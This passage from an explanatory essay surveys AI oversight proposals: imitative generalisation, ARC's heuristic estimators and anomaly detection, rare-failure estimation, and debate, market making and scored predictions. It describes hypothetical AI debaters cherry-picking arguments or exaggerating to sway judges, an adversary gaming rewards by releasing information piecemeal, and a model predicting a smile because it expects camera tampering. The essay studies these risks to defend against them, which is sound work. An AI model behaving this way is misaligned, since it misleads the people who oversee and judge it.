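The search has to compare far more candidates than people could read, so networks trained to imitate people's judgments would also do most of the work in the first two steps. The score for each candidate is

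log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Prior(*z*) is the probability a person gives to *z* before seeing the data. Each past case is an input *x*, such as a photograph, with a known label *y*, such as "husky". P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability a person gives to the correct label after seeing *x* and assuming *z* is true. The sum runs over all the past cases. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives this score from Bayes' rule. If the cases are independent, the highest-scoring *z* is the one a person would consider most probable after studying all the data, although nobody has to consider more than one case at a time.

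People have to make predictions with *z*, so a text that sounds sensible but leaves out the real lessons gets a low score. Asking a network to explain each of its answers would not be a substitute, because the explanation need not match how the network reached the answer.

### A guidebook to dog breeds

Barnes illustrates the method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* with labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and new photographs in which some huskies stand on grass. A network could do equally well on the labelled photographs by learning that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog or that it is a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on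 new cases. It concludes that standard testing can't provide assurances of safety.

Suppose we have 20 labelled photographs, ten of huskies on snow and ten of greyhounds on grass. One candidate guidebook describes a husky as a fluffy, wolf-like dog, and another as any dog on snow. With either book, people give the correct label a 95% probability in every photograph, so each book scores 20 × ln 0.95, or about −1.0, for prediction. But people who know what dogs are, even if they know nothing about breeds, will find the first book much more plausible. If they give it a probability of 1 in 100 and the snow book 1 in 100,000, adding the natural logs of those probabilities brings the total scores to −5.6 and −12.5. The search therefore picks the first book, and people who use it will recognise a husky on grass.

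The same problem arises with honesty. People can train a model only on questions whose answers they can check. On those questions, a model that gives true answers may behave identically to one that gives whatever answers people would find convincing. The two models differ only on the questions where people need help. Barnes hopes that people can choose between such possibilities when they can see what the model has learned.

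However, plausibility decided between the two guidebooks only because they predicted equally well. Suppose the snow book let people give each correct label 99% instead of 95%, because snow is easy to spot. It would gain about 0.04 in log probability per photograph and overtake the better book at 168 photographs. With a million photographs, raising the probability of each correct label by a factor of 1.0001 would outweigh prior odds of about 10^43 to one. It is hard to see how anyone could judge plausibility finely enough to say whether a guidebook deserves such odds.

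Large data sets contain mistakes and quirks, and Barnes pointed out in the interview that these favour the wrong kind of model. An honest model of the world will fail to predict a mislabelled photograph, while a model that accounts for how the labels were produced may get it right. A very short guidebook that said only "copy the output of this big neural network" would also predict extremely well, but people using it would again be trusting the network's own generalisation. To prevent this, they would have to penalise that instruction so heavily that any guidebook revealing more of what the network has learned would score higher.

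### Debating a library

A useful *z* would probably be too long for the judge to read. Christiano imagines it as a library of facts and rules of thumb, with two AI systems debating what to predict about a new case if everything in it is true. Each side quotes the short passages that support its prediction, and the judge reads only those.

A debate could then end either with a step of reasoning the judge can check or with a passage from *z*. In the physics example, the judge would look up when arguments from energy work better than arguments from forces. Alice couldn't invent experience, because the passage existed before the debate and the library as a whole had been scored against the data. If she left out an exception on the next page, Bob could quote it.

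It is much harder for a judge to decide how plausible the whole library is. Irving, Shah and Hubinger (2022), in *Learning the Smooth Prior*, disagree about whether debate can do this. Shah suggests the usual method of splitting the question. Alice says the library has a probability of 10^−30, made up of 10^−13 for the first half and 10^−17 for the second half given the first. Bob replies that the second figure should be 10^−11, and they continue until they disagree about a single sentence. (Probabilities this small are not a problem in themselves, because small doubts add up over a long text and the search needs only to compare one library with another.)

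Irving objects that the probability of the last sentence still depends on everything else in the library. For example, four rewordings of "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" might each be 90% likely, as might "tomatoes are usually red". The rewordings are nearly always true or false together, so there is about a 90% chance that all four are true and an 81% chance that all five sentences are. Treating the five as independent would give 59%. A judge could sort five sentences into two groups, but a network can produce a long series of sentences that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no clear place to divide it.

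Irving hoped the probabilities of small groups of statements might be enough to work out the probability of a library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be exactly right. Consider the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with the same probability. Now replace the last statement with "the roll is 2 or 3". Every pair still has probability 1/4, but the three statements can never all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore make an impossible set of statements look plausible by showing the judge only the pairs.

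Shah expected more capable debaters to find more of these exceptions, so the groups might have to grow as the debaters improved. Irving thought a fixed safety margin might be enough, if researchers understood how the approximation fails. No one in the exchange had a protocol for this.

Irving did see one possible advantage of giving the judge *z* over ordinary cross-examination. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that stimulus spending makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. If he is right, the two positions conflict, but Alice could defend each in a separate debate without contradicting herself in either. A method that checks the whole of *z* would look for such conflicts across all possible conversations. Hubinger suggests getting a similar effect within debate by letting Bob consult a copy of Alice from before she saw the question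 and quote its answer to a different question.

### Whether people can use what a network knows

All of this assumes that a text can hold what the network learned, but reading a text may be a poor substitute for experience. Barnes notes that explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than teaching someone with examples, and that people looking for features they can name may do worse than people relying on unconscious pattern recognition. Christiano similarly expected people who read *z* to forecast less well than someone who had spent years practising on the original data, and even less well than a network trained on it. One proposed remedy is to let people consult AI assistants or a debate about *z* while predicting, but this brings back the problem of judging a library.

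Dog breeds are also an easy case, because people are good at visual tasks. Barnes said in the interview that writing out everything AlphaFold knows would be "horribly inefficient", and that a person reading it would have no idea what was going on. Feldman and Skolnick found that AlphaFold 3 relies on a protein's evolutionary relatives, but a biologist couldn't predict a structure from that finding alone.

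Christiano originally hoped that a second network could stand in for an enormous *z*, producing any part of it on request. In a later comment, he said he had moved away from this idea, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He now expected that a *z* able to compete with a neural network would have to look much like the network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training. Irving also thought this was likely. The judge would then receive the heuristic in its original, unreadable form.

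Barnes therefore considers a compromise in which *z* is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that a certain neuron detects dog ears. The search would adjust the network and the notes together to find a combination that people find plausible and can use to make correct predictions. People could leave some parts unexplained. A blind person with only a written guidebook would have to work through a photograph pixel by pixel, but could label it fairly easily using the outputs of parts marked "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat".

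The notes might be wrong. If the search labelled a snow detector "husky detector", people would still predict the training labels correctly. Barnes hopes they would notice that nothing from the ear, tail or coat detectors fed into it, and give the combination a lower score. That check works because people already know that a dog's breed has something to do with its body. In the earlier example of a scan, where a faint texture goes with a disease for no known reason, the texture would look just as suspicious as the snow. People might throw out a real discovery if they relied on their sense of what is plausible, but without it they would have no protection against a false pattern.

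Some evidence suggests that people can learn from a network this way. Barnes reports that the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the parts of several vision networks respond to, learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by exploring it. Chess grandmasters have also learned concepts from the program AlphaZero. Neither example shows that people can recover everything a network has learned, which a judge would need to do to trust that nothing important was missing. Barnes's example is also an informal observation, and good guidebooks on dog breeds already exist.

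Even a perfect *z* wouldn't make the final network safe. That network learns by imitating people's answers to a sample of questions, and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that it could still fail very rarely. Suppose it trains on *N* answers, then answers 10*N* more questions, and each of its answers has a 1 in 10*N* chance of being catastrophic. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average behaviour, and that rare failures need a separate solution. The method helps by giving people enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer.

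In 2021, Barnes said that the researchers had no version of the approach that seemed likely to work, though completely impractical versions would do roughly the right thing. *Notes on Learning the Prior* leaves open whether it is time to give up and work directly on interpreting trained networks. Both routes produce something a person has to understand, but a formal account of the network's behaviour might avoid that requirement.

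## The case for formal heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that Christiano leads, is looking for explanations of neural networks that a program can evaluate without a person having to understand them. ARC wants to formalise a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use when they can't find a proof. It isn't looking for proofs because even simple facts about small networks may have no proof that anyone could find.

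### Guessing the number of twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) begin *Formalizing the presumption of independence* by asking how many such pairs there are below some number *N*. A random number near *N* is prime with probability 1/ln *N*. Calculating how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime is extremely hard, so mathematicians start by treating the two events as independent and multiplying their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln *N*)². Near 10,000, that is about one number in 85.

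This default is the presumption of independence, and it holds only until someone points out a connection. In this case, if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other small divisors mostly lower that chance, and the net effect is to raise the estimate by about 32%. Summed over all numbers below a million, the original estimate is about 6,250 pairs and the corrected one is about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

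The same reasoning can go badly wrong. For *x* and *x* + 1 the first guess is again 1/(ln *N*)², but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair of primes. For the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, the presumption of independence predicts with probability 1 that there is a solution in positive whole numbers. There is none, because an algebraic identity connects large solutions to smaller ones. The probabilities in these estimates account for chance, but not for a connection that nobody has noticed.

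Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of those on the list. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal definition of a good argument, they had little protection against their own bias.

### Turning the guess into a procedure

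A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity *X* and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a best guess at the value of *X*, written Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a proof checker, which can't confirm a claim without a complete proof, an estimator returns a number even with no arguments and revises it when someone adds one.

An AND gate outputs "true" only when both of its input signals are true. Suppose each signal is true half the time. Given no arguments, the estimator treats the signals as independent and puts the chance of "true" at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If someone then points out that both signals are copies of the same input bit, the estimate rises to 1/2, because the signals are always true together. If one signal were instead the opposite of the other, the estimate would fall to 0.

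In a slightly larger example from the paper, two gates are each true 3/8 of the time, and the output is true when exactly one of them is. Presuming that the gates are independent gives a 47% chance that the output is true. The right answer is 25%, because the gates share an input and tend to agree. A program could avoid such mistakes by tracking the correlation between every pair of gates, but a circuit with a million gates has about 500 billion pairs. An argument can therefore be just a list of the correlations worth tracking, with the program treating the rest as zero.

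Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- Anyone who can prove that a quantity is never negative can give the estimator an argument that keeps its estimate from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
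- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, extends the tracking of pairs to groups of three, four or more variables and lacks only the third property. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have mean 0 and variance 1, *Y* has a correlation of 0.9 with both of the others, and the program hasn't tracked the correlation between *X* and *Z*. It sets that correlation to 0 and estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing correlation would give a sensible 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could make that repair for pairs, but they knew of none for larger groups that avoids exponentially more work. Replacing every negative answer with 0 would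 lose information and break the rule about sums.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates were too low, it should already have raised them.

### How an explanation could support an intuition

Suppose a network gave the right answer in 940 of 1,000 past cases. From this track record, we can treat those cases as a sample and infer that the next answer has about a 94% chance of being right. With a heuristic argument, we would start from the network's weights, follow what each layer does to its inputs, and deduce that about 94% of the answers should be right.

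ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the second kind of estimate mechanistic, and gives an extreme example of how it differs from sampling. In it, a crude argument suggests that a function of *n*-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^*n*, because it has found no reason to treat those 100 outputs as evidence about the others. It may answer 1 only if given an argument that explains why the function always outputs 1.

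This strictness should help with new cases, because a program that has an explanation of why a network was right before can test whether that explanation still applies. Christiano and colleagues imagine a network predicting that a camera will show a smiling face. The network usually predicts this because it expects a smiling person in the room, but it would make the same prediction if it expected someone to tamper with the camera. The explanation of its past accuracy covers only the first case, so a program could flag the second. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection and describes it as a way to determine whether outputs look good "for the right reasons".

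In a debate, Alice could then submit a chess network's 90% evaluation together with an explanation of the network's accuracy. The judge would run a program to check that the explanation works and covers the position on the board. If the program flagged the position, the judge would give the evaluation no special weight. ARC expects such explanations to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible, so they differ from guidance written for the judge to read.

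A list of a network's correct answers shouldn't count as an explanation of its success. If a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, the chance of doing so by luck is 1 in 2^1000. Going through the questions one by one replaces one large coincidence with a thousand small ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the fact, minus the explanation's length. They consider this exact formula too crude, but it favours a 100-step argument that makes the network's success likely over a 1,000-step list.

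There is also a limit to what anyone can deduce from a network's weights. A network's accuracy on a fixed set of training cases is a mathematical fact, as is the result of a chess position with best play, but whether a faint texture in a scan will accompany a disease in next year's patients is an empirical question. An explanation could show that the network relies on the texture and that this accounts for its past success, and it could flag a scan where the network reached the same diagnosis in another way. But it couldn't show that the texture will still accompany the disease at a different hospital.

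### Why there should be an explanation to find

ARC's plan fails if some networks are accurate for no reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes up the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Gowers was asking why mathematicians believe some statements before anyone has proved them. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would feel sure there was an explanation.

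ARC's formal version uses reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. If a circuit scrambles strings of 30 bits, about a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If it behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should. The coincidence is that none does, which would have a probability of about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns all the final zeros into ones.

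The conjecture says that there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a reasonably short argument, and decides whether to accept. For every circuit with the property, some argument makes the program accept. For 99% of random circuits, no argument does. ("Fast" and "short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit.)

Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. That would imply that every logical tautology has a short proof, which most complexity theorists doubt. Requiring only 99% allows the program to accept arguments that are convincing but not conclusive.

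A trained network resembles these special circuits because random weights would almost never give such accurate answers. If the conjecture is false, a network might work well without any reason short enough to write down, and ARC says it might then change its research direction. Even if the conjecture is true, finding the good arguments it guarantees could be hopeless. ARC also suspects nobody can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics.

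Many patterns in mathematics hold for a long time and then stop, so a very broad version of Gowers's principle would be false. ARC's Jacob Hilton has explained that the principle doesn't cover every small surprise. For example, ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen for no particular reason. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes using random neural networks as the baseline, which brings the conjecture closer to the systems ARC wants to explain.

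Christiano thinks it very likely that explanations of what a network does exist. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives less than even odds to ARC's second bet, that finding such an explanation is not much harder than training the network.

### Estimating the chance of rare outputs

Rare failures are a good test for heuristic arguments because a track record provides little information about them. A system that fails once in a hundred million cases will almost certainly pass a test of 3,000. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often each of three small language models would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) on random inputs. They measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and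 one in a billion. They allowed the estimation methods only about 65,000 runs.

One method used the presumption of independence. It split the model's internal state on each run into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real states into over four billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these artificial states that would lead to the token. Two other methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected their estimates for having favored those inputs. The table gives the average losses, where 0 is perfect. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

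| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the model's scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Presumed independence | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, one input position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, allowing for combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row shows what ordinary sampling can achieve, since 65,000 runs would almost never produce any of these tokens. Presumed independence did better than the first row but worse than searching, and its advantage shrank from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.46 in the largest. Extra samples helped only up to a point, so the main problem was that the two parts weren't independent.

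Searching fails when it can't find an input that produces the output. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input for a given 256-bit result, but anyone could estimate that result's probability as 2^−256 by treating the bits as random. Wu and Hilton therefore still favour looking for better methods that use the model's internals. Their experiments were also far simpler than the failures people worry about, which usually involve long outputs or actions in the world.

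*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new way to score these estimates and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be broken into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last. Wu and Hilton had pointed out that an earlier method of this type still needed to find inputs that produce the output.

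### Results on untrained networks

In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling at estimating what networks do. It doesn't expect to outperform sampling on every network, so its matching sampling principle is only that, roughly, every network has a short explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. ARC hopes that an estimator that always matches sampling will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, about three million samples are enough to estimate the overall chance as 10^−18, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10^18 samples. Also in 2025, ARC found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, including estimating the chance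 that a random logical formula comes out true.

The main result so far is about networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates such a network's average output without running it on any inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The method is a refined form of cumulant propagation. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes the averages of the neurons' values, the correlations between pairs of them, and the relationships within larger groups.

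For networks of a fixed depth with *n* neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that the method can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/*n* of the time if the permitted error is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common type. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

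The new method did even better on rare events. Sampling with *N* runs is nearly useless for probabilities well below 1/*N*. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method was sometimes within 30% of the right answer for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N*. It still often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't seriously tried to make it fast.

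A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no intuition to explain. Training can make complicated relationships among many neurons important, and the method doesn't track those. ARC suspects that the estimator will need advice about which relationships to track, updated at every step of training, but doesn't yet have a way to produce it. ARC's public contest, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes, is also about random networks. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

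### When a debater chooses the arguments

If ARC builds an estimator that works on trained networks, the judge could let Alice and Bob submit arguments to it and read off the result. This would work well in the AND-gate example. If Alice defended the estimate of 1/4, Bob would point out the shared input bit, and the estimator would correct the estimate to 1/2.

A valid argument can make a heuristic estimate worse, because the estimate depends on which considerations the estimator has seen. A proof, by contrast, is equally good whoever supplies it. For example, say a sum has 1,000 unknown terms, half of them +1 and half −1. The estimator starts at 0, which is correct. Alice then calculates all the terms and submits only the 500 positive ones. The estimate rises to 500, even though her calculations are all correct.

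Bob can correct this by submitting the negative terms. But Christiano and colleagues show that giving both sides equal turns doesn't work in general. In a finite version of their example, 1,000 terms are +2 and 2,000 are −1, so the true total is again 0. Each debater submits one term per turn. The estimate is +500 after 500 turns each and +1,000 after 1,000 turns each. Bob then needs another 1,000 turns to bring it back to 0, and by then the debaters have submitted every term. In the original version, the series is infinite and its terms shrink so that the true sum is finite, but the estimate grows forever as the debate continues. Knowing that the answer lies between two limits doesn't solve the problem either, because in another example the debaters can push the estimate back and forth between the limits indefinitely.

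Learned heuristics may often have this lopsided form. A network that reads scans might weigh three strong signs of disease against thousands of faint signs of health. If the debaters name one sign per turn, the debater arguing for disease has a large advantage, even when the network correctly classifies the patient as healthy.

The judge could have a program pick the considerations at random instead. But that is sampling again, so the judge could no longer detect rare failures. The judge could also consider how the debaters chose their arguments. If Alice's best argument is weak, for instance, that is some evidence that she has no strong one. Christiano and colleagues think a judge would need to reason this way about arguments from an untrusted source, but their estimators cannot do so, because they are given only the arguments and not who selected them or why.

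A judge could be stricter and accept an estimate only if no further argument can change it much. The twin-prime estimate seems to meet this standard, since any large revision would be a major discovery in number theory. Christiano and colleagues make this stability a goal for their estimators, and they think cherry-picking causes lasting trouble only for "poorly behaved" quantities. They have no definition that separates these quantities from others, so a judge couldn't tell in advance whether a network's judgment was one of them.

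Even for a well-behaved quantity, somebody has to find the missing correlation. It is easy to see why *x* and *x* + 1 are almost never both prime, but the identity that rules out solutions to *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ is hard to find. Until someone finds it, an estimator will wrongly predict with certainty that solutions exist, and Bob will have nothing to submit, which leaves the judge no better off than with an obfuscated argument.

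ARC hopes to build the explanation with a search procedure while the network trains, rather than rely on debaters, who each have a side to defend. But ARC also wants to use the estimates in training, by adjusting a model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. Training would then favour any model whose risk the estimator underestimated, so the plan also calls for an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure.

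## The case for replacing argument with scored predictions

A debater who can't explain an answer can still be scored on a prediction. Suppose Alice's intuitions about governments are right 90% of the time, and she senses that a certain government will survive until spring. If she has to argue in an ordinary debate that it will fall, she can claim to foresee the fall without any penalty. But suppose the judge records her probability that it will fall, waits until spring, and gives her a score equal to the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her expected score is then −0.33 if she reports the 10% chance of a fall that she believes, and −2.08 if she reports 90%. Bluffing therefore lowers her expected score, even though she doesn't have to explain her intuition.

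Researchers have proposed several schemes that reward AI systems for predicting well instead of arguing well. The schemes differ in what the systems have to predict, and in some, Alice's intuition is no more useful than it was in a debate.

### Why winning is the wrong reward

In Barnes and Christiano's example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% nearly always beats one who says 98%. The expected logarithmic scores put the two in the opposite order:

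- honest: 0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098
- exaggerated: 0.98 ln 0.9999 + 0.02 ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.184

Barnes and Christiano therefore train debaters to maximise their expected score, not their chance of winning.

Adding up the scores from several claims before declaring a winner reduces the exaggerator's advantage, but slowly. If the claims are independent, the exaggerator still finishes ahead 82% of the time after 10 claims, about half the time after 35, and 13% of the time after 100. A winner-take-all contest can therefore reward exaggeration even if it uses a proper scoring rule.

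### Betting on what the judge will think

Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (written in 2014, reposted in 2020) describes an early scheme of this kind. In it, two experts disagree, and the judge could work out who is right but doesn't have the time. The judge asks them to bet on who would win the argument. If one expert refuses an even bet, the judge can side with the other without hearing their arguments.

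If both experts are confident in opposing answers, the judge makes a profit. Suppose each will risk $200 to win $100, which makes sense only for someone at least two thirds sure of winning. The judge takes the other side of both bets. The loser pays the judge $200 and the winner collects $100, so the judge earns $100 whatever the decision. An expert might accept a bad bet of a few cents to look confident, so the judge keeps raising the stakes. Eventually, either the two experts' odds roughly agree and the judge can adopt them, or the profit is large enough to pay for hearing the argument.

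The experts can also bet on claims within the argument, such as whether a certain study is too flawed to use. Christiano suggests that they bet minutes of the judge's attention instead of dollars, and that anyone who runs out can make no more claims. If there are *N* similar claims, he would limit the stake on each to about 1/√*N* of the total to reduce the role of luck. With 100 claims and 100 minutes, the experts could stake 10 minutes on each claim. The stakes would add up to 1,000 minutes, ten times what the judge has, but the judge never needs to hear most of the disputes.

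Similarly, Barnes and Christiano's debate rules make a debater give up a small part of their score to choose which claim the debate turns to next. This stops a dishonest debater from raising the same question forever.

Bets like these could save a lot of time when a good argument exists but is too long to hear. They don't help Alice if no argument would convince the judge, because she and Bob are betting on what the judge will believe, not on the facts. She should expect to lose even if her intuition is excellent.

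### Market making

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
2. The adversary sees this prediction and makes a statement intended to change it as much as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the statement and predicts again. The two repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a limit.
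4. The judge reads all the statements and gives a final probability.

In training, the predictor's loss at each step depends on how far that step's prediction was from the judge's final probability. The adversary's loss is smaller the further its statement moves the next prediction. After training, people keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

Suppose the question is whether a government will fall by spring, and the predictor starts at 30%. The adversary points out that a coalition partner has left, and the prediction rises to 60%. The adversary then adds that the partner has promised to support the budget, and the prediction drops to 45%. The procedure ends if nothing else the adversary can say would change the prediction. A well-trained predictor would have said 45% at the start, because it would have anticipated both statements.

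The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market. If a share that pays $1 for "yes" costs 50 cents, a trader who can raise the chance of "yes" to 80% can buy shares, act, and expect a profit of 30 cents on each. If the price stays stable with such traders in the market, that suggests nothing they can do would change the probability much. In Hubinger's scheme, arguments take the place of the traders' actions, and a stable prediction is an estimate of what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that could make a difference. Hubinger hopes this will cover more than a debate, which presents only the two most convincing positions.

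The scheme requires the predictor and the adversary to be myopic, meaning that each optimises only its current step. An adversary that planned ahead could increase the total movement in the prediction by releasing its information in small pieces. Suppose it knows ten facts on each side of a question, and each would move the prediction by about 10 points. If it alternated between the sides, it could move the prediction twenty times, for a total of about 200 points. If it gave all the facts for one side and then all the facts for the other, the total couldn't exceed 100 points, assuming the prediction started and ended at 50%. Hubinger argues that detecting whether a model plans beyond one step should be easier than detecting how far ahead it plans, but has no proven way to do either.

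### Fewer questions for the same amount of the judge's time

A commenter under Hubinger's post objected that market making can answer fewer questions than debate. Suppose the judge must find the sum of a million numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, Alice and Bob can keep halving the list, as in the prime count, and get down to a single number in about 20 rounds. In market making, the judge has to work out the answer from the adversary's statements and has no reason to trust a statement about half the list, so the judge needs about a million additions. Debate can solve problems in PSPACE, while market making can solve only those in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to check.

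Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. If the predictor already sums every list of 500,000 numbers correctly, the judge can check the total for a million by adding two of those sums. The predictor would learn to sum single numbers first, then pairs, and so on. With this change, market making could in theory handle any problem a computer can solve.

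But the judge would then be trusting answers they can't check, and the quoted questions might not be any smaller. The commenter imagined a predictor that justifies 2 + 5 = 8 by citing 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. Hubinger thinks a judge could in principle insist on smaller questions each time. Outside arithmetic, though, it is often unclear what "smaller" means. For example, the question of whether a government will fall has no obvious smaller version.

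Another objection in the comments is that training may never settle on the right answer. Once the predictor always gives the final answer immediately, no statement can change its prediction, so the adversary gets no reward. An adversary that revealed facts only some of the time would keep the predictor uncertain and get more reward. Hubinger answered that such an adversary wouldn't be myopic in the required sense, but said nobody knew whether the proposed ways of enforcing myopia would work.

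### A trial with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with 16 language models. In each trial, the same model played both the predictor and the adversary. The predictor answered a yes-or-no question with a probability, and the adversary wrote one sentence to change that probability. They repeated this until the predictor had made ten predictions or its last three were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the first and last predictions on five tests of factual knowledge, common sense and moral judgment.

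The Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the test. For the GPT and Llama models, the averages ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. The largest gain for any model was 20 points, but the last prediction was less accurate than the first in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, though they don't break that figure down by model or test.

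These results are little evidence for or against Hubinger's proposal. Gho and colleagues didn't train the models with its losses or use a judge whose final belief the predictor had to match. They told the adversary not to make anything up, and they describe the method's handling of deceptive models as unexplored. They didn't test reconsideration without an adversary, so the gains may come partly from giving a model several chances to reconsider. The stopping rule is also loose, because predictions of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 count as agreement even though they fall on both sides of 50%.

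### What settles the prediction

Predictions could be scored against the judge's belief after hearing the arguments, the results of a resource-intensive test of a few randomly chosen predictions, or the actual outcome.

Suppose people want to know whether a plan will fail. Alice's intuition correctly gives a 90% chance of failure, but she has no argument for it. The available arguments favour the plan, so a judge who hears them all will put the chance of failure at 30%. The table shows Alice's expected logarithmic score for stating 90% and for stating 30%.

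| What settles the score | Alice says 90% | Alice says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's final belief | −1.64 | −0.61 |
| A reliable test, with a 1% chance of happening | −0.003 | −0.011 |
| Whether the plan fails | −0.33 | −1.12 |

Christiano's bets and market making both base the score on what the judge believes, so they reward a good understanding of what will persuade the judge. Under this kind of scoring, Alice does better if she hides what she knows. She gains nothing from knowledge she can't support with an argument unless the score depends on something beyond persuasion.

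Neither of the two apparent ways around this works without outside evidence. Alice could persuade the judge by citing her track record only if somebody had already compared her earlier predictions with what happened. If the judge instead adopted the predictor's number, any number would match the judge's belief, so training would not favor the true one.

### Testing a random sample

Testing a few predictions can be enough because the chance of a test doesn't change which answer gives the best expected score. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of asking experts whether ten published studies would replicate. A proper scoring rule still favours honest answers as long as there is some chance that somebody will repeat at least one of the studies and the experts don't know in advance which one.

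The incentive does get weaker. Suppose Alice makes 5,000 claims, each 98% likely to be true, but always states her confidence as 99.99%. About 100 of them will be false. If the judge tests a random 1% of all her claims, on average only one of the 50 tested will be false, and there is a 36% chance that none will be. In that case, every test slightly rewards her for exaggerating. The judge could multiply the scores by 100 to make up for testing so few claims, but this would also multiply the effect of luck.

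The test must also check the answer by some means other than a longer debate. If a laboratory repeats the experiment, an intuition Alice can't explain may help her predict the result, but if an expert panel spends a month on the arguments, she still has to predict what will persuade the panel. A company could test a system that chooses AI experiments by running a random sample of those the system rejected.

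### Long delays and questions that never resolve

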